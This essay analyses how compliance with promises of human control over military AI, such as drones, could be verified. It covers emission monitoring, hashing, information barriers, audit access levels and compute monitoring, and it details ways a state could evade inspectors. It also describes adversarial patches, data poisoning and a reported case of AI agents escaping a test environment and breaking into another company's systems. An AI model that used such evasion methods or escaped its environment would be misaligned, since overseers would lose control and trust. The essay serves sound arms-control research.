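Suppose the drone's target-recognition software sits in a quarantine zone. It scans a road with twelve vehicles, picks out one truck, labels it a rocket launcher and sends the operator a picture. The operator has a few seconds to decide and taps "approve". The fire command then goes through the checkpoint to the weapon. An inspector who traces the command back finds that a human approved it, so the drone passes inspection even though a closed AI chose the target.

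Whether this is a loophole depends on the commitment. If the parties agreed only that a human must give the order to fire, the drone complies and the inspection result is correct. If they agreed that a human must choose the target, inspectors have to trace the coordinates as well as the fire command, because the coordinates determine who dies. Mittelsteadt's centaur checkpoint would fail under that commitment. Most armies would probably refuse such a strict rule, since finding targets is one of the main things they want AI to do.

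To prevent the closed software from swapping targets after the operator's approval, the checkpoint could store the approved coordinates and block the weapon's release if they later changed by more than, say, 20 metres. This would work well for a building but badly for a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour, which covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. To hit the truck, the drone needs constantly updated coordinates, which come from the closed software.

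The owner could also give the operator a second view of the scene from an ordinary commercial camera, connected through an open zone. The operator would then see the other eleven vehicles as well as the one the AI selected. Inspectors could examine this camera freely without learning how good the secret one is.

The verification zone must also extend to the operator's console, because if the console's software is closed, inspectors have to presume that an AI could press the button. The military radio between the console and the drone can stay closed if the open console signs each approval with a secret key and the checkpoint verifies the signature. The radio can then delay or lose an approval but can't forge one. An officer could still give the key to a program, as with the approval codes in the earlier example.

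None of these changes makes the operator think before approving. Inspecting the zones can show that an operator had the power to refuse a target and some of the information needed to do so. Records of each engagement are better evidence of whether operators ever used that power.

### Looking for AI chips

States that refuse to show any code might still let inspectors look at the hardware. Mittelsteadt suggests checking whether a subsystem contains an AI chip, a processor designed for neural network calculations. Such chips perform many multiplications at once, use less precise numbers to save time, and keep memory close to the processor. If the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, an AI probably doesn't control it. He assumes that a brief look at a circuit board reveals fewer secrets than reading the code would, so an owner might even let inspectors look through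 the whole drone.

But ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly, and Mittelsteadt admits that they may be enough for small drones. He argues that larger systems need faster chips, that an army paying millions for an autonomous weapon will buy the best ones, and that a weapon slow enough to do without them may not be much of a threat. The last claim is doubtful, because a weapon that takes several seconds to recognise a target would be too slow to stop a missile but could still destroy a parked fuel truck.

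Mittelsteadt also relied on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs, chips designed for a single purpose, in this case AI. He inferred that inspectors could soon identify most machines containing AI by their chips. McKinsey published the forecast in January 2019 and Mittelsteadt repeated it in February 2021, so five years have passed since either date. The forecast covered AI systems in general and is weak evidence about weapons.

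His inference works poorly for small drones, whatever the overall share turned out to be. Manufacturers now often put an AI accelerator on the same chip as an ordinary processor, as in phones. An inspector who finds such a chip in a drone can't tell whether the army uses the accelerator or just bought a cheap, widely available part. Finding no accelerator isn't conclusive either, because a hobbyist computer such as the Raspberry Pi can run a small image-recognition model on its ordinary processor. The method may work better for larger drones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that certain kinds of drone will rely on powerful AI chips.

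Inspectors could get more from the method by confirming that a circuit has too little computing capacity to run AI, instead of confirming that it has no AI chips. A weapon-release circuit needs to check a signature and close a switch, which takes very little computing. The parties could require it to use a controller with, for example, 32 kilobytes of storage. A model with a million weights is tiny by current standards, but even at one byte per weight it needs about a megabyte, roughly thirty times what the controller could hold. Inspectors would still have to check the wiring, because an AI elsewhere could send the controller commands.

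Mittelsteadt describes chip inspection as blunt and recommends it as a first pass to decide which systems need closer study. Inspectors would also need an agreed list of features for recognising AI chips, which would have to be revised continually.

### Checking that the software stays the same

An owner can update a drone as soon as the inspectors leave, so Mittelsteadt adds methods for detecting later changes, which he calls sustained verification.

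One method uses cryptographic hashes, like those in the sealed engagement records, to check the drone's code. Inspectors keep a hash of the code they have examined and compare it with a hash of the drone's code on the next visit. Mittelsteadt shows how compact a hash is by converting the 39,808 words of the King James Version's Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters.

Hashing each zone separately is much more useful than hashing all the drone's software together. An army may retrain its target-recognition model every week without breaking any rule, but each update would change the hash of the whole drone. The code that checks approvals should change rarely, so a change in that zone's hash would be worth investigating. If the drone ran a public autopilot program and little else, a rival could also work out which version it used by hashing each published version and comparing the results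 with the whole-drone hash.

Mittelsteadt thinks it extremely unlikely that someone will break the best hash functions and make altered code produce the original hash. He notes that hackers have failed to break the one behind Bitcoin despite an enormous financial incentive. A cheat could more easily have the drone run altered software, keep a clean copy in storage and compute the hash from that copy. To detect this, inspectors would have to read the working memory with their own equipment or rely on attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which software is running.

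He also imagines a device that hashes the drone's code from time to time and broadcasts the result to an observer. This would cut the time to detect a violation from months to perhaps hours. But no army wants a drone to transmit anything unnecessary on its way to a target, so the device would probably have to stop transmitting in wartime, which is when a government would be most tempted to remove the human.

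The other software method is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it with the drone's code on later visits. Because they would compare the code directly, two different programs couldn't pass as the same by sharing a hash. This advantage over hashing is small, since Mittelsteadt considers that danger very remote, and the drawbacks outweigh it. According to his report, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA estimated that an attacker could defeat the best existing techniques with about a day's work. The inspecting side would also hold a working copy of a rival's weapon software, which it could run and search for flaws. Mittelsteadt thinks hashing is probably more secure for now.

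### Monitoring a processor's emissions

Electronic devices give off faint radio signals, known as Van Eck radiation, as they compute. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting an inspected drone with a sensor that learns the normal pattern of these signals and alerts inspectors if it changes, without needing to read any code. He doesn't expect the sensor to identify what a drone's algorithms do, because a drone runs many programs at once and their signals overlap. He sees this limit as an advantage, since the sensor would reveal that something had changed without revealing many secrets.

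His evidence is a DARPA-funded study which, he says, detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. In it, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, recorded signals from a clean device and cut them into short overlapping pieces, each covering about five millionths of a second. These pieces formed a dictionary of normal activity. They then monitored a device that might carry malware, replaced each piece of its signal x with the closest dictionary entry y, and calculated the squared difference:

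e = (x − y)²

The system raised an alarm if the average of e over a short stretch rose above a threshold. It did not need an example of the malware in advance.

The team first tested three small programs on a circuit board. They added either ransomware or code that floods a network with traffic, or made subtle changes to the programs. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen infected run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The scores for ransomware and network flooding were above 99.5 per cent. Changes to the programs were harder to detect. To catch all of them, the team had to accept false alarms on up to 1 per cent of clean runs for two programs and up to 12 per cent for the third.

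These changes most closely resemble an update that removes a drone's approval step, and the tests included only 22 infected runs of this kind. So the figure of over 99 per cent, which seems to come from the AUC scores, is not a detection rate for the cheating that would worry arms control inspectors.

In a second set of tests, Khan and colleagues monitored a medical syringe pump, a soldering-iron controller and a robotic arm, all running on the Arduino UNO, a very simple computer. One attack was only two lines of code. They tested 25 clean and 25 infected signals for each device, and detected every attack without a false alarm. That is impressive, but 75 clean tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The sensor was also a magnetic probe placed at the device. In the separate tests with an antenna up to three metres away, scores fell slightly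 with distance, and dropped to 67 per cent when the team added heavy noise.

Drones are harder to monitor than these devices. Khan and colleagues say that the dictionary could grow too large for bigger programs. They explain that a program with twenty nested either-or choices has more than a million possible paths, too many to record. They leave multi-core processors to future research. On a board running Linux, which adds activity of its own, they could reliably detect an intrusion only if it was about four times as long.

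Related work from the same university, Georgia Tech, addresses some of Mittelsteadt's concerns about ageing chips and changing surroundings. In *REMOTE*, Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of differences between copies of the same device, changes over time, plastic enclosures and nearby electronics. They report false alarm rates below 0.1 per cent and detection rates above 99.9 per cent in all these conditions, but they did not test conditions like those of a drone flying past a radar jammer.

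Both teams assume that the monitor starts with a trustworthy recording of the clean device. A hospital protecting a syringe pump can supply one, but a government planning to cheat could supply a recording that already includes the forbidden behaviour. Inspectors could reduce this danger by recording the signals themselves just after examining the verification zone. The monitor would still detect only code that runs, so a wartime mode that waits for a secret command would leave hardly any trace in peacetime. The method may also miss a new model with the same structure as the old one, because the signal depends mainly on the sequence of instructions, and a retrained model can run the same instructions on different numbers.

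Better sensors would also weaken Mittelsteadt's claim that emissions reveal just enough. The final report of the DARPA-funded project, *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021), describes methods for identifying individual types of instruction from the signal. A sensor that precise would help inspectors notice a small change, but it would also reveal much more about the rest of the drone. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes the same trade-off for AI verification generally, where better analysis improves detection but also makes it easier for inspectors to infer things they should not know.

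### How many drones to check, and how often

Illustration 1: sampling a fleet. An army has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered 50 of them. Inspectors choose 60 at random, and they recognise an altered drone whenever they open one. Their chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(950, 60) / C(1000, 60) ≈ 0.96

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no altered drone. So 60 inspections give about a 96 per cent chance of exposing the cheating.

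The chance of detection depends much more on the share of altered drones than on the size of the fleet. With 500 altered drones out of 10,000, the same 60 inspections still give about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the army altered only five out of 1,000, the chance would fall to about 27 per cent, and inspectors would have to open some 450 drones to reach 95 per cent. On Nitze's standard this may not matter, as five drones rarely change a military balance. If inspectors recognised an altered drone only half the time, their chance of finding any of the original 50 with 60 inspections would be about 78 per cent.

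The calculation also assumes that the army presents its whole fleet and can't influence which drones are inspected. Even then, sampling works best against slow cheating, such as replacing approval chips by hand. An army that could remove the approval step from every drone overnight has no reason to alter 50 of them before an inspection.

Illustration 2: false alarms. To catch a sudden update, inspectors fit all 1,000 drones with emission sensors that check them every hour. Each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, roughly the upper limit that Sehatbakhsh and colleagues report, though they didn't test hourly checks on a fleet. The expected number of false alarms is

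1,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 24 a day

or nearly 9,000 a year. If the army really altered one drone that day, its first alarm would arrive among two dozen false ones. Inspectors couldn't visit a base each time, and after a few weeks they might stop paying attention.

Inspectors could instead wait for two alarms in a row from the same drone. If false alarms are independent, that happens by chance about once every six weeks across the whole fleet, while an altered drone should keep triggering its sensor. But an ageing chip or a nearby power line could also set off the same sensor hour after hour, in which case the second alarm would add little information. A fleet-wide update would be more dangerous than a change to one drone, but also much easier to recognise, because hundreds of sensors would respond at about the same time. This assumes that the new code ran and that the army had left the sensors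 switched on.

### What researchers have built since 2021

Mittelsteadt ended his report by asking for research on how to build the zones into weapons, what emissions can reveal, and how to do this work with other countries. Emission monitoring has advanced furthest, largely because companies and armies want it for their own security.

Zajic and colleagues published their final report in May 2021, three months after Mittelsteadt's, although the project had ended in August 2020. They tested their system at distances from one foot to 600 feet and say it met all of DARPA's targets. They also worked on processors with several active cores, a problem Khan's team had left open. Later researchers moved to more realistic computers and surroundings. Paganini, a security writer, quotes a study that identified malware on a Raspberry Pi running full Linux with 99.89 per cent accuracy. That study sorted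 signals into known types of malware and harmless activity, which is easier than detecting a change nobody has seen before. In *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis*, Miller (2022) worked on removing background noise from the signals.

All of this research helps an owner find an intruder. So does a newer tool, described in Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* (2026), that examines crashed drones for signs that someone deliberately corrupted, or "poisoned", their AI models. An arms control inspector might one day use a similar tool on a drone recovered from a battlefield. But a tool that finds sabotage won't necessarily detect a forbidden function that the owner installed on purpose.

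The zones and checkpoints have made much less progress. No government appears to have built a weapon with them or tested whether an inspector could rely on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains the nearest later idea, which is to attach secure devices to the AI chips in drones so that a state could prove something about how the drones make decisions. It calls the idea "still quite speculative" and warns that if the devices only verified behaviour, a state could stop the verification and break its commitment at any moment. A device that blocked forbidden commands would be harder to evade, but an army would have to trust hardware in its weapons that was designed partly to satisfy an enemy.

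Other proposals call for inspecting factories instead of finished weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes visits to military production sites to check that states aren't developing particularly powerful new weapons. It identifies a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as large barriers. Such visits could detect a secret production line, but not a software update to drones that had already left the factory.

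CSET doesn't appear to have published a follow-up to Mittelsteadt's report. CSET's *Annual Report* (2026) describes its recent work on military AI, including a study of thousands of procurement documents that show which AI goods and services China's armed forces are trying to buy, and from whom. That research doesn't need Beijing's permission, and neither would a test of Mittelsteadt's zones. The United States could build one drone with an open release circuit, have one team of engineers try to cheat and another try to catch them, and publish how often the cheating succeeded.

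## Access and secrecy in classified systems

An army could probably show inspectors a weapon-release circuit without revealing much. Most of what inspectors might ask to see next is more sensitive. Armed forces classify their AI systems, often for reasons unrelated to cheating, so a state that keeps all its commitments may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

### What classification withholds

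Classification can hide the fact that a system exists. This secrecy can prevent an enemy from building decoys against a target-recognition program, but it also prevents inspectors from asking to see the program. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes how investigative reports drew attention to the software that Israel's forces used to generate targets in Gaza. Israel has since said little about how the software works, though it denies that AI selects targets without human involvement.

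An enemy who knows a system's design can work out how to interfere with it. If a drone navigates by comparing the ground with a stored map, jamming satellite navigation is a waste of effort and smoke may work better. Training data can expose an army's intelligence sources. A thousand close-up pictures of a rival's new tank would suggest that someone in the factory or the regiment took them. Marijan also warns that too much openness could show outsiders how to poison the data by planting examples that teach the model something false.

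An enemy who learns the software's performance limits knows when to move. If it can't recognise trucks in fog, convoys will travel in fog. Operating rules specify when an operator must approve an attack and what the drone does if it loses contact. An enemy who knows that the drones turn back when the radio link fails will jam the radio. Yet an inspector checking a promise of human control needs to see these same rules.

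Secrecy matters more for a model than for a human gunner because every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, whereas two gunners looking at the same disguised truck may disagree. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman describes stickers that make an AI mistake a street sign for something else, and reports Hava Siegelmann's suggestion at a DARPA event that an attacker could similarly make a tank look like a delivery truck. An enemy who found such a pattern by studying one inspected drone could paint it on every tank. Distance and lighting would spoil some of these disguises, and the drones' owner could retrain the model after noticing the problem, but might lose a battle before then.

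Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which lets an army's own operators understand a system, from external transparency toward other states. She expects armies to accept the first much more readily, and thinks extensive audits by outsiders are unlikely.

### Why mutually desirable agreements fail

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between proof and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Their argument has five premises:

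1. Arming is expensive, so rivals could often agree on a limit that leaves both better off.
2. A state will keep to the limit only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating.
3. Sometimes satellites and spies can provide that assurance from outside, and the rivals need no inspections.
4. When they can't, the inspected state has to let the other side in. More access gives a better chance of detection.
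5. The same access reveals information that would help the other side in a war. Beyond some point, the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement.

The second premise sets a minimum level of access and the fifth sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection arrangement is acceptable to both sides, and they keep arming even though both would have preferred a deal.

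Coe and Vaynman express the minimum mathematically. Leaving aside their discount for future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the programme's cost. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, since the other side withdraws it if the programme succeeds or is detected.

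Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 39 per cent chance of catching it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the requirement rises to 94 per cent. Monitoring must therefore be very close when cheating works quickly, which is a problem for limits that depend on software, such as the drone's approval step.

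Iraq's weapons inspections show how badly the trade-off can turn out. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both guarded him and was responsible for hiding weapons work. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters, so Saddam had reason to fear inspections. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A government that refuses to open a classified targeting system could face the same suspicion, even if it has kept its commitments.

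Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, since checking those limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The trade-off between access and secrecy can also ease. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspections of its own sites on those terms. The eventual treaty worked with narrower access, including a sensor at the missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections had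 more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. Some of the secrecy around military AI may have similar motives.

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents at home can easily make their case only because states refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them.

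They may be too optimistic about inspecting AI in one respect. They argue that if inspections exposed no military secrets, rivals could always reach a deal, because the inspected state could keep adding access until cheating was certain to be found. That is plausible for factories. But inspectors with every file for a neural network might still be unable to tell what it would do in a situation they hadn't tested, so even a state with nothing to hide could fail to prove that it was complying.

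### How better monitoring can make things worse

Vaynman argues that better sensors and analysis are not enough, because an inspected state also needs "demonstrable control", meaning proof that the monitoring collects only what the parties agreed. A fixed camera provides a good deal of this, because its owner can limit the resolution and the line of sight. A human inspector provides less, because the state can't erase what the inspector remembers. Vaynman rates AI analysis poorly. The inspected state can't tell what a rival's software might infer from harmless-looking data, and the rival won't explain the software because it is also secret.

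Daley describes how this concern can create a feedback loop. Suppose an army gives inspectors a daily count of the attacks its operators approved. The inspectors combine the counts with satellite pictures and work out which units are short of operators. The army notices and switches to monthly totals. Politicians on the other side object that a monthly total could hide a week of unapproved attacks, and they demand access to the control stations. That alarms the army even more. Better analysis has made the inspectors more likely to catch a violation, but it has also made agreement less likely.

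In Daley's account, politicians matter because no instrument determines how much doubt is acceptable. He traces this point to Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and illustrates it with the 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

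Seismology could do little to settle how many inspections would be enough. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve their chances, but neither figure is clearly high enough to deter a cautious government, or clearly too low.

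Opponents of a nuclear test ban could point out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces it left. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Debates about hidden functions in military AI could easily follow the same pattern, since someone can always imagine a function that inspectors would miss.

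Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else in the data, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The parties would have to test how much other information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other sources. He also wants joint panels to test claimed ways of cheating before negotiating positions harden. He accepts that these measures would only slow the loop. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work against a hostile state.

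Daley's argument is plausible, but he offers no case in which a better sensor reduced the room for agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit Cold War satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible after similar talks had failed in 1964, but satellites needed no access to Soviet bases. The danger Daley describes applies mainly to monitoring that requires the inspected state's consent, and even there the missile-plant sensor helped because it revealed so little. Daley was writing about declaring large AI training runs. Weapons are more secret, so the problem would probably be worse for them.

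Baker is more optimistic, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states let foreign inspectors get close to sensitive equipment. He concludes that secrecy concerns about AI chips would be manageable if researchers developed ways to inspect the chips without exposing the data on them. His comparison is weaker for models inside weapons, because knowing a flaw in a shared model might help an enemy defeat every weapon that uses it, while knowing where a missile base is helps an enemy attack only that base.

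### Levels of access

The secrecy a state gives up depends on what inspectors can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that most later work uses. With black-box access, an auditor can only put inputs into a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and allows fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that can bring out dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documents and details of how the owner uses it.

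Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors can run any test on the model but can't copy its weights. This would suit a military inspection much better than handing over the weights, because a rival with its own copy could search for weaknesses for years.

Applied to the small attack drone, the levels support different claims.

| Access | Claims it can support | What remains uncertain |
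|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The drone waited for approval in the situations tested | Other situations, and whether the answers came from the fielded model |
| Some internals (grey-box) | The answers are probably genuine | Most hidden abilities |
| All internals (white-box) | The model probably lacks an ability, even after some retraining | Wiring, orders and what operators do |
| Code, documents and records (outside-the-box) | No command path bypasses the operator, and operators approved last year's attacks | Whether the papers match the weapon |

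*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That may be true when an auditor tests the same service the public uses, but a ministry could give inspectors a specially prepared drone. Inspectors can be misled even when the builder is honest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside testers can't cover the vast number of possible inputs, and that safeguards on a released model can hide what it is capable of. Inspectors might therefore see a drone refuse an order that the army's own version would obey.

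*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides the newest evidence on how much access helps. The researchers gave simulated auditors different amounts of model access, data and computing power. In one experiment, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a question or its response to a different one. A cheating state might make a similar substitution. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. In another experiment, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. Access to a single layer gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

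An inspected state might therefore be able to offer only part of a model's internals. But the manipulation experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, far simpler than a large language model, and the researchers trained their simulated auditors on examples already labelled as honest or manipulated. Inspectors would have no labelled examples of a rival's past deceptions, and the builder might have designed the model to defeat their methods.

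Outsiders can rarely examine more than an AI system's outputs, even at civilian companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls deeper access "currently highly limited" and says it depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation that followed the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A defence ministry is unlikely to give a rival more access than OpenAI gave investigators it had let in voluntarily.

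Negotiators should also define these levels in any treaty that names them, because researchers use the names differently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a partial view inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to a deployed system's logs, instructions and tool records, but not its weights. An army that uses a company's model may be able to provide those records but not a view inside the model. A treaty that listed the files to be provided would prevent this confusion.

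Logs are probably more useful than model weights for verifying promises of human control. Whether a person approved an attack depends on the control station, the wiring and the orders, none of which appear in the weights. A state could therefore support a claim of human control without disclosing its model, though it would have to reveal some of its operating rules.

### Managed access and information barriers

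Under managed access, inspectors enter a sensitive site, but agreed rules let the inspected state shield secrets that don't bear on compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules for challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every room. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

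At a drone control station, the army might cover the map screens but leave the approval console visible. Inspectors could pick 20 attacks from a numbered list and examine the records with the place names removed. Hiding some parts while showing others works less well inside a computer, because a program that inspectors can't examine may be able to alter one that they can, whereas a covered machine can't secretly change the machine beside it. The CSET zones are meant to address this by controlling what passes between them.

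Taking a measurement to verify compliance can reveal classified information. For example, the radiation from a nuclear warhead can show whether it is genuine, but a detailed reading would also reveal its design. An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The warhead stays in a closed container while the computer compares the reading with an agreed standard. The computer then shows the inspector only a green or red light and erases the data.

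Both sides have to trust the box, but the warhead's owner worries that it might store the reading, and the inspectors worry that it might show green whatever it measures. They can reduce both worries by building it from simple parts and letting each side take apart randomly chosen copies, much as the missile inspectors did with their neutron detectors.

Vaynman also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. In one version, the warhead's owner secretly loads counts into the detector beforehand. If a genuine warhead would produce 700 counts, a figure the owner wants to hide, the owner loads 300, and the inspector sees only the total of 1,000, which both sides have agreed in public.

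The owner could cheat by loading a detector with 600 counts to suit a fake that produces 400. To guard against this, the owner prepares two detectors, one for a warhead already accepted as genuine and one for the object being tested, and the inspector decides which detector goes with which. There is an even chance that the detector loaded with 600 counts goes with the genuine warhead, giving a total of 1,300 instead of 1,000 and revealing the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of catching the fake is about 97 per cent.

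### What an information barrier for AI would need

An AI equivalent would run a test on a secret model and report only whether it passed. The parties would first have to agree on the test, which for the drone might check whether the software waits for approval in each of 1,000 simulated attacks. The inspectors would have to keep the scenarios secret beforehand, or the builder could train the software to behave well in those particular scenarios. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists among its best practices keeping test content secret and running it on infrastructure open to examination.

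Inspectors can still learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they ask enough questions. Suppose they want to know the distance at which a drone stops recognising trucks, somewhere between zero and ten kilometres. They could ask whether it succeeds at five kilometres, then at 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten answers would locate the limit to within about ten metres. The parties would need to restrict the number and type of questions as well as the form of the answers.

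The two sides would also need hardware that neither could secretly control. This is harder for AI than for warheads, because a modern AI chip has billions of components and nobody can check them all by taking it apart. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre that could run tests without exposing private information. They think serious work could make rules for computing in data centres verifiable within a few years, but they rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. Small drones may be easier to verify than that rating suggests, because their recognition models might fit on an old, simple processor that both sides could examine, and a laboratory test doesn't need to run fast.

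Finally, inspectors would need proof that the model they tested is the one in the field. They could select drones at random from ordinary units and have the barrier compare a hash of each drone's model with the hash of the tested one. The barrier would have to read the running software, not a stored copy. An army that retrained its model every week would need 52 tests a year. The rival might also learn from the results how often the army updates its drones and which units share a model and therefore its weaknesses.

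The barrier could hide some of this by checking each drone against a list of approved versions and reporting a single result for the whole sample. Inspectors would learn whether all 60 drones carried approved software, but not whether they all carried the same version. To verify a promise of human control, the comparison would have to include the code that waits for the operator, because an army could change that code without changing the model.

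## Monitoring chips and data centres

An information barrier tests one model at a time, and only a model that the inspected state hands over. Most recent proposals focus instead on monitoring compute (the chips and processing used to train or run AI) in the data centres where developers train large models. If inspectors knew where a country's AI chips were and what work they had done, they could detect a secret training run without finding the model it produced.

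The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for monitoring computing power. First, developers need a lot of it to train a leading model, and the amount they use has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, large clusters of chips need buildings and power, so they are easier to find than data or algorithms. Third, a government can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Fourth, inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they work. Fifth, very few companies make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a register of new chips could begin at a handful of factories.

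### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one of the most detailed schemes. Their study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not had formal peer review. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for, and inspectors would then have to establish four things:

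- The declared work took place as described.
- The models, data and code involved obey the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The declarations leave out no large cluster.

A cheater needs only one gap, so the regime is about as strong as the weakest of these checks. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

One layer of verification uses security features inside AI chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software can then use a secret key in the chip for attestation, which could confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that an output came from a particular model. A related feature, confidential computing, could act as an information barrier, because both sides supply their data in encrypted form and see only the result. The UK AI Security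 Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic. To deal with hidden clusters, chips could also require a regularly renewed licence to work.

These features would give inspectors the most precise view of a chip's work, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements with it. If today's chips turn out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

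Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. A network tap is a separate device that records a random sample of this traffic, so inspectors do not have to rely on the AI chips' own security. They would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. For example, a cluster declared to be answering customers' questions would look suspicious if its chips were exchanging the kind of data that training requires. Engineers could fit some taps to existing equipment, but to capture all the traffic they would have to redesign hardware very close to the chips. Inspectors also could not interpret encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

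Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would pair them with a small cluster, trusted by both sides, that repeats random pieces of the declared training and checks that the results roughly match. They would then use the sensor readings to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If that work should have used 70 per cent of the monitored cluster's capacity but the power readings suggest 95 per cent, the owner would have to explain the difference. The readings don't reveal what the extra work was, and a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

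The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff regular meetings with inspectors, anonymity and perhaps rewards. These programmes rely on AI projects involving many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Interviews could also expose what employees are trying to hide, because a group that has agreed on a lie may not tell it consistently. National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the inspected state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies.

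These methods need little new technology and could start soonest. Their success depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal those people are. AI systems that take over engineering work will reduce the number of people who know about it.

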